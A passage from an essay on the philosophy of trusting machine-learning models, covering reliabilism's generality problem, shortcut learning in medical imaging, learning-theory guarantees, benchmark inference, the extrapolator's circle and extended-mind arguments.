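Conee and Feldman asked for a principled way to choose the kind of process, one that gives plausible verdicts and keeps to the spirit of reliabilism. The narrowest possible description fails because it covers only this one output. The process is then 100% reliable if the output is right and 0% reliable if it is wrong, so every true belief counts as justified.

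A common rule in statistics is to use the narrowest group with good data. Here that might be the last row, but with only 40 results, the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The rule also makes justification depend on which records somebody kept. James Beebe proposed in 2004 dividing the cases only by factors that change the share of correct answers, and stopping when no such factor is left. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that there is nearly always another such factor, so the division ends in groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

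Other theories face the problem too, because anyone who uses past frequencies to judge one patient has to choose which group's frequencies to use. A model's maker makes that choice by specifying a population, a camera and a setting and reporting the model's accuracy under those conditions. But a patient can meet every condition and still belong to a subgroup for which the model makes far more errors.

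Stefan Buijsman offered a partial answer in 2023, which Grote and colleagues summarise. He argues that a process needs to be reliable only in a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones, but that the range must be wide enough that the link between input and output is not accidental. This rules out judging reliability on a single case and probably also on the national average. It still requires a measure of similarity, and choosing between the hospital and the scanner type means deciding which similarities matter.

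### What a track record leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the right group, the user would still have to find out how well the model does in it. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model (one built from a large neural network). The record of deep learning in general doesn't help because nobody has counted the failed models, and any one model may be far better or worse than the average. A specific model's test results are more relevant, but equally well-tested models can behave differently in use, and in some fields extreme cases are much more common than one would expect from a test set.

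Users know the limits of many instruments from how they work. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39 °C because mercury freezes, and users can know this without a record of failed readings. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes how scientists now use learned models as measuring instruments too. What these models measure depends partly on training data and design choices that users seldom see. Clinicians, for example, adopt image-analysis models without systematic knowledge of how these models fail outside the setting where developers validated them.

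Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but not for the reasons that justify relying on instruments or human experts. Computational reliabilism is one attempt to say what the reasons are. It lists four safeguards: formal verification and validation, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that the last two presuppose that a field has settled standards for using the model, when the arrival of models tends to unsettle those standards. The theory may therefore assume what it should provide. This objection is weaker where people can check outputs independently, as when astronomers inspect a sample of the galaxies a model has sorted.

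### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh argues that even a reliable model isn't enough, because users who act on an output without further inquiry need to know that it is right. The main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), is a model that detects Covid in chest X-rays. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, which differed in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the model learned to use that space to classify the images.

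If the model is right about a patient, the doctor is a little like someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock when it happens to be 8:14. That person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first well-known examples in 1963.

The clock comparison isn't exact, because reading a clock is a sound method that met with bad luck, whereas the Covid model depends on luck every time. Vandenburgh therefore adds a second comparison. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, that is not enough to hold it liable for a crash caused by an unidentified bus, although the accusation would usually be true. A disease model can likewise be accurate without distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

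To rule out such cases, Vandenburgh uses the safety condition, on which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong. Let w be the actual situation and d a measure of distance between situations. The output is safe if it is true in every situation w′ where the model gives the same output and

d(w, w′) < ε.

This distance is between situations, not images. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes most of the pixels but hardly changes the situation. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the model would receive the same pixels as it would for the sick patient, but the situation would be very different.

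A model might flag every Covid patient but also every patient with SARS, a related disease. About 1% of its positive results would be wrong at a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 1 SARS patient, and 33% would be wrong at a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients. Even when the model correctly diagnoses Covid at the second hospital, the patient could easily have been one with SARS, so the doctor there doesn't know that the diagnosis is right.

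Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as near when its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. A hospital could then estimate safety, but the generality problem returns, because the share of SARS patients may be 33% in the hospital, 5% on one ward and 60% this week.

Safety doesn't require a model to ignore every irrelevant feature. Suppose a model has to report x, which is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant y, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

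z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. The value of y affects z but never the answer, so the model is always right. A program that highlights which features a model used would flag y, and a user should treat that as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

### Could stable surroundings be enough?

A model that recognises gulls by the water behind them will do well wherever gulls appear over water and similar birds don't. Vandenburgh says such a model may be very reliable in practice but is unsafe, because it would call a warbler in front of water a gull. But Vandenburgh also says a model only needs to withstand the shifts that users can expect. People can know they are looking at a zebra even though someone could in principle have painted a mule to look like one, and a model likewise doesn't have to resist attacks that nobody is likely to make.

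These two positions are compatible only if warblers appear near water fairly often. If they almost never do, the shortcut is harmless under the second position, so stable surroundings can be enough even with the safety condition.

The user still needs a reason to think the surroundings are stable, and that reason is easier to find if the user knows what has to stay the same. A birdwatcher who knows the model relies on water can avoid using it in a zoo. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti explains why people often lack this knowledge. In Ratti's account, scientists control a tool to the extent that it responds to the standards of their field ("tracking") and that one of them can follow how it reached a result ("tracing"). For biologists, both conditions hold at each step of a standard method for copying DNA. The features behind a learned model's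 output, however, may not match any human concept, so scientists have trouble anticipating shortcuts.

A stable shortcut may also give the user no new information. Suppose hospital staff use a portable machine to X-ray patients in bed when they suspect Covid, and the model has learned to recognise images from that machine. Its outputs will be right about as often as the staff's suspicions, because they only reflect those suspicions.

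### Guarantees relative to an assumption

The mathematics of learning offers guarantees, but these also depend on assumptions. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, divides the error of a function h, which training picks from a set H, into two parts:

error of h = lowest error in H + (error of h − lowest error in H).

The theory limits only the part in brackets. If H is finite and training picks the function with the fewest mistakes on m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ this part is no larger than

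√(2 · ln(2|H|/δ) / m),

where |H| is the number of functions in H. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.6 percentage points. If the best function in H errs on 3% of cases, the chosen one will probably err on at most 7.6%. If the best one errs on 40%, the same guarantee allows 44.6%.

Sterkenburg calls such a guarantee model-relative. "Model" here means the set H, which represents what people assume before they see any data. No method can do without such assumptions, since every learning algorithm does badly in some situations where another does well, as the "no free lunch" theorems prove.

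The guarantee, like a test score, covers only cases from the training distribution, so it can't justify a belief when the application conditions fail. When nobody has checked those conditions, it supports only the claim that if the new cases come from that distribution, the model's error is probably close to the lowest achievable in the hypothesis class H.

Any justification of the assumptions rests on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg accepts David Hume's argument that a search for ultimate foundations ends in scepticism. The alternative is a pragmatist view, which Sterkenburg finds in Charles Peirce and later philosophers. On this view, people always start with beliefs they have no real reason to doubt, and the useful question is how to improve them.

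That seems right for much of medicine. A hospital can take for granted that eyes in the next town work like those of its own patients. But a new camera is a real reason for doubt, and pragmatists would investigate it too.

### Prediction and accommodation

A correct output may also be weaker evidence for a model than it seems. Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation, in which a theory fits evidence it was built to fit. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, and many philosophers think the observation of this bending supported the theory more than it would have if Einstein had adjusted the theory to match it.

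Pizzochero and Ratti apply this distinction to learned models. In their account, an output can be an accommodation even if the model has never seen the input. Training selects a model for its fit to patterns, so a correct answer is an accommodation to the extent that the new input shows the same patterns. In their lymph-node experiment, new slides from the training hospital show the same signs of cancer and the same stain, so correct answers on them are accommodations. Slides from the second hospital share only the signs of cancer, so correct answers on them are only partly accommodations.

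They argue that the mixture is mostly accommodation. Their scale of distance from the training examples runs from 0 to 1. Correctly classified patches from the second hospital had median distances between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on how many training examples the comparison used, and the range for the first hospital was almost the same (0.10 to 0.18). For the protein model ESM-2, the 5,583 correct answers had a median distance of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.43.

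These scores may overstate how familiar an input is, because they use the model's internal numbers. A network that was never trained to tell dogs from cats can give both nearly the same numbers. Pizzochero and Ratti also say the scores are useful only for comparison, so 0.17 doesn't mean 83% of the patterns were familiar.

Their conclusion about evidence doesn't depend on the scores. A model that relied on the first hospital's stain would do just as well on other slides from that hospital, and only slides with a different stain can reveal the problem. Success under shifted conditions is therefore the strongest evidence for a model, although errors are also more likely there. A user who stays within the tested conditions may get reliable outputs without learning why they are reliable.

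### From a benchmark score to a claim

A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed task, a data set, a way of scoring and a public ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, analyse the conclusions people draw from benchmarks in the way that psychologists analyse intelligence tests. Someone's score is a measurement, but the claim that this person will do a job well needs further assumptions. In symbols,

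M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the conclusion. They identify five steps, each with assumptions of its own.

| Step | What people conclude | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new cases from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and scores on one measure are informative about others |
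| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, its classes and what success means |
| Predictability | No model could do better | The models were varied, the data sufficient and the relevant features measured |
| Decision | People should act on the output in a certain way | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

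ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, shows how a conclusion can fail at the second step. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Later studies with other image collections found a similar pattern. ImageNet is therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting how often a model will be wrong.

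The third step also has problems, because the official scoring accepts an answer if the right label is among the model's five guesses. A model gets full marks if it correctly guesses "miniature schnauzer", even if its other four guesses are absurd. Five sensible guesses for a picture of a dog in a street count as an error if none of them is the exact breed.

Conclusions drawn from poor scores also depend on assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American teenagers were doing at 15, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Larger samples or unrecorded facts about the families might have allowed better predictions, so these scores alone don't show that lives are unpredictable.

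Listing the assumptions shows a user which ones remain unchecked, though it doesn't make them true. For example, a hospital with a new scanner has no evidence that the model extrapolates to it, even if there is strong evidence that the model generalizes.

### The extrapolator's circle

Testing the extrapolation step may seem to require the knowledge that the model was supposed to supply. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, for animal experiments. Researchers can use a substance's effects on rats to predict its effects on humans only if the two species are alike in the relevant respects. But to know that, they seem to need to know already how the substance affects humans, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary.

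A clinic that buys a model is in a similar position. The model's accuracy will carry over if images and disease are related at the clinic as they were in the test. The clinic could show that this relationship holds if it had enough correctly labelled cases of its own, but it could then use those cases to measure the model's accuracy directly.

Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms stage by stage. Researchers work out how a substance acts in the animal, then compare it with humans only at the stages where the species are likely to differ. If any earlier difference would show up at a later stage, checking the later one is enough. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but not readily in mice. Researchers were able to study how the body processes the poison without having to poison people, and the results indicated that rats were the better guide to humans.

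This method works for only part of the process that leads from a patient to a model's output. A clinic can compare its camera, image settings and definition of disease with those in the maker's test. The rest of the process happens inside the model, and if the model uses a shortcut that nobody has identified, the clinic doesn't know which other differences to look for.

The clinic can also escape the circle by labelling a small sample. A hundred labelled cases give a rough error rate for the next ten thousand, so the model still saves nearly all the work. The circle is a serious obstacle only when even a small labelled sample is unavailable, for instance because the outcome takes ten years to appear.

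### Adequate for what?

Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than how accurately it represents the world. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model and its target.

Some differences from the design conditions don't matter for a given purpose. Suppose a new camera adds 10 percentage points to every patient's predicted risk. A hospital that uses the model only to decide whom to see first gets the same order as before, so it doesn't need to rule out this shift. But a hospital that treats everyone above 30% will treat too many people.

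The purpose also affects how much evidence a user should want. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan compares a model that detects skin cancer with one that claims to detect sexual orientation from faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and wrongly accepting it could encourage persecution, so Sullivan demands much more independent evidence for it. Even the cancer model was accurate only on white skin, so it may be adequate at some clinics but not others.

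But adequacy for purpose doesn't solve the generality problem. Parker distinguishes a model's adequacy in a single use from its adequacy in a type of use, which means that success is very likely in uses of that type. We can be certain of the first only after the use, and the second requires someone to choose the type. Specifying the purpose also doesn't show that a new setting resembles the old one. But it leaves a clinic with fewer differences to compare or test with labelled cases, which makes the extrapolator's circle easier to escape.

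### Rules for applying rules

Even if the maker has written good conditions, someone still has to decide whether this patient meets them, and any further rule for deciding that would also have to be applied. Immanuel Kant described this regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* and concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't learn from rules. A doctor can know many excellent rules of medicine and still misapply them, and Kant thought that examples and experience were the best remedy.

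A program can act as a gate on a model's inputs, for example by measuring sharpness and rejecting blurred images. But the gate has conditions of its own, and someone has to judge whether they hold. Adding a second gate to check them would raise the same problem.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a more radical version in the *Philosophical Investigations*. A signpost alone doesn't determine whether to walk in the direction it points or the opposite way, and a note explaining how to read signposts could also be read in more than one way. He concluded that following a rule can't always require interpreting it, not that rules are meaningless. Explanations come to an end, and people follow signposts because they have grown up with the custom and been trained in it.

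John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, found a related difficulty in the 1970s, the qualification problem. A boat can take someone across a river unless it leaks, has no oars, has oars that don't fit, and so on without end. Even someone who applied every rule perfectly could never finish writing this one down. McCarthy's remedy was to reason by default, which he made precise in 1980 under the name circumscription. In a simple form, the rule is

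boat and not abnormal → can cross,

and the program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the facts it has imply otherwise. If it then learns of a hole in the boat, it withdraws the conclusion.

Users of learned models reason in much the same way when they trust an output unless something warns them not to. This is unavoidable, but its reliability depends on whether they get the warnings they need. If nobody records that the clinic changed its camera, users will keep trusting the output.

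*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) explains why better programming can't remove the problem. A proof that a program is correct shows that it matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. Smith's example is an American early-warning station in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The officers doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

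The officers didn't need to have a rule about the moon or even know what had gone wrong. This supports the reply that practice stops the regress, since competent people notice that something is odd without consulting a list. However, the officers had information that didn't come from the radar, while a nurse with a normal-looking photograph and result may have nothing else to go on.

Practice can also end the regress in a bad habit. Many Tesla drivers had a lot of experience with Autopilot, and long uneventful trips probably taught them to pay less attention. Wittgenstein's argument explains how people can follow a rule at all, but it doesn't show that their habits will suit new situations. To develop habits that do, they need practice that includes failures, with feedback soon enough to learn from.

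### A model as part of someone's thinking

Some people consult a model so constantly that it may seem to be part of their own thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend such a view about a notebook in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

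Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He always has it with him, can find things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. A chatbot on a phone can have the first three features but usually lacks the fourth, since its answers are often new to the user. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

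Automatic trust is a problem if the user can't tell when the model stops working. A user who checks no answers has no protection when the model's conditions fail, but checking every answer means treating the model as an adviser rather than trusting it automatically. Clark argued in 2015 that trust can be automatic and still careful, because the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources are without conscious effort. For example, people often feel that a memory may be unreliable.

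Such estimates need evidence, though. Otto might notice a smudged page or an old date in his notebook, but a model can give a wrong answer as fluently and confidently as a right one. Its maker can also change it overnight without the user knowing.

Counting the model as part of the user's mind therefore doesn't make its outputs more justified. Under reliabilism, the person and the model together become the relevant process, which still has to be reliable in the circumstances. But it does change whose mistake an error is. If Otto's notebook is wrong, he holds a false belief of his own rather than having received bad advice.

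Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, makes a more modest comparison and treats scientific knowledge as a tool for reasoning. Boon accepts that machines can match fingerprints, sort images and find patterns, often better than people. But in Boon's view, people need knowledge they can understand in order to ask relevant questions, analyse a problem, design an intervention or see a useful analogy.

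Boon imagines that Robert Boyle and other early scientists had fed their measurements of gases to a learning machine. They would have got good predictions of pressure, but no gas laws or concept of gas molecules. They would also have lacked one way of telling where the predictions stop working. Anyone who knows that gases consist of molecules can work out that the simple gas law must fail at very high pressure, because the molecules then take up much of the space. A user who has only the fitted function would have to discover this from its errors.

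People can learn a tool's limits by trial without understanding the tool, but only after someone has crossed a limit and someone has noticed the harm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works, and they gave it to children for most of a century before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

A user who doesn't know a model's limits can still reason with it when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A chemist can test a molecule that the model suggests, and a programmer can run code that it writes. The check then justifies the belief, so only the check's conditions have to hold.
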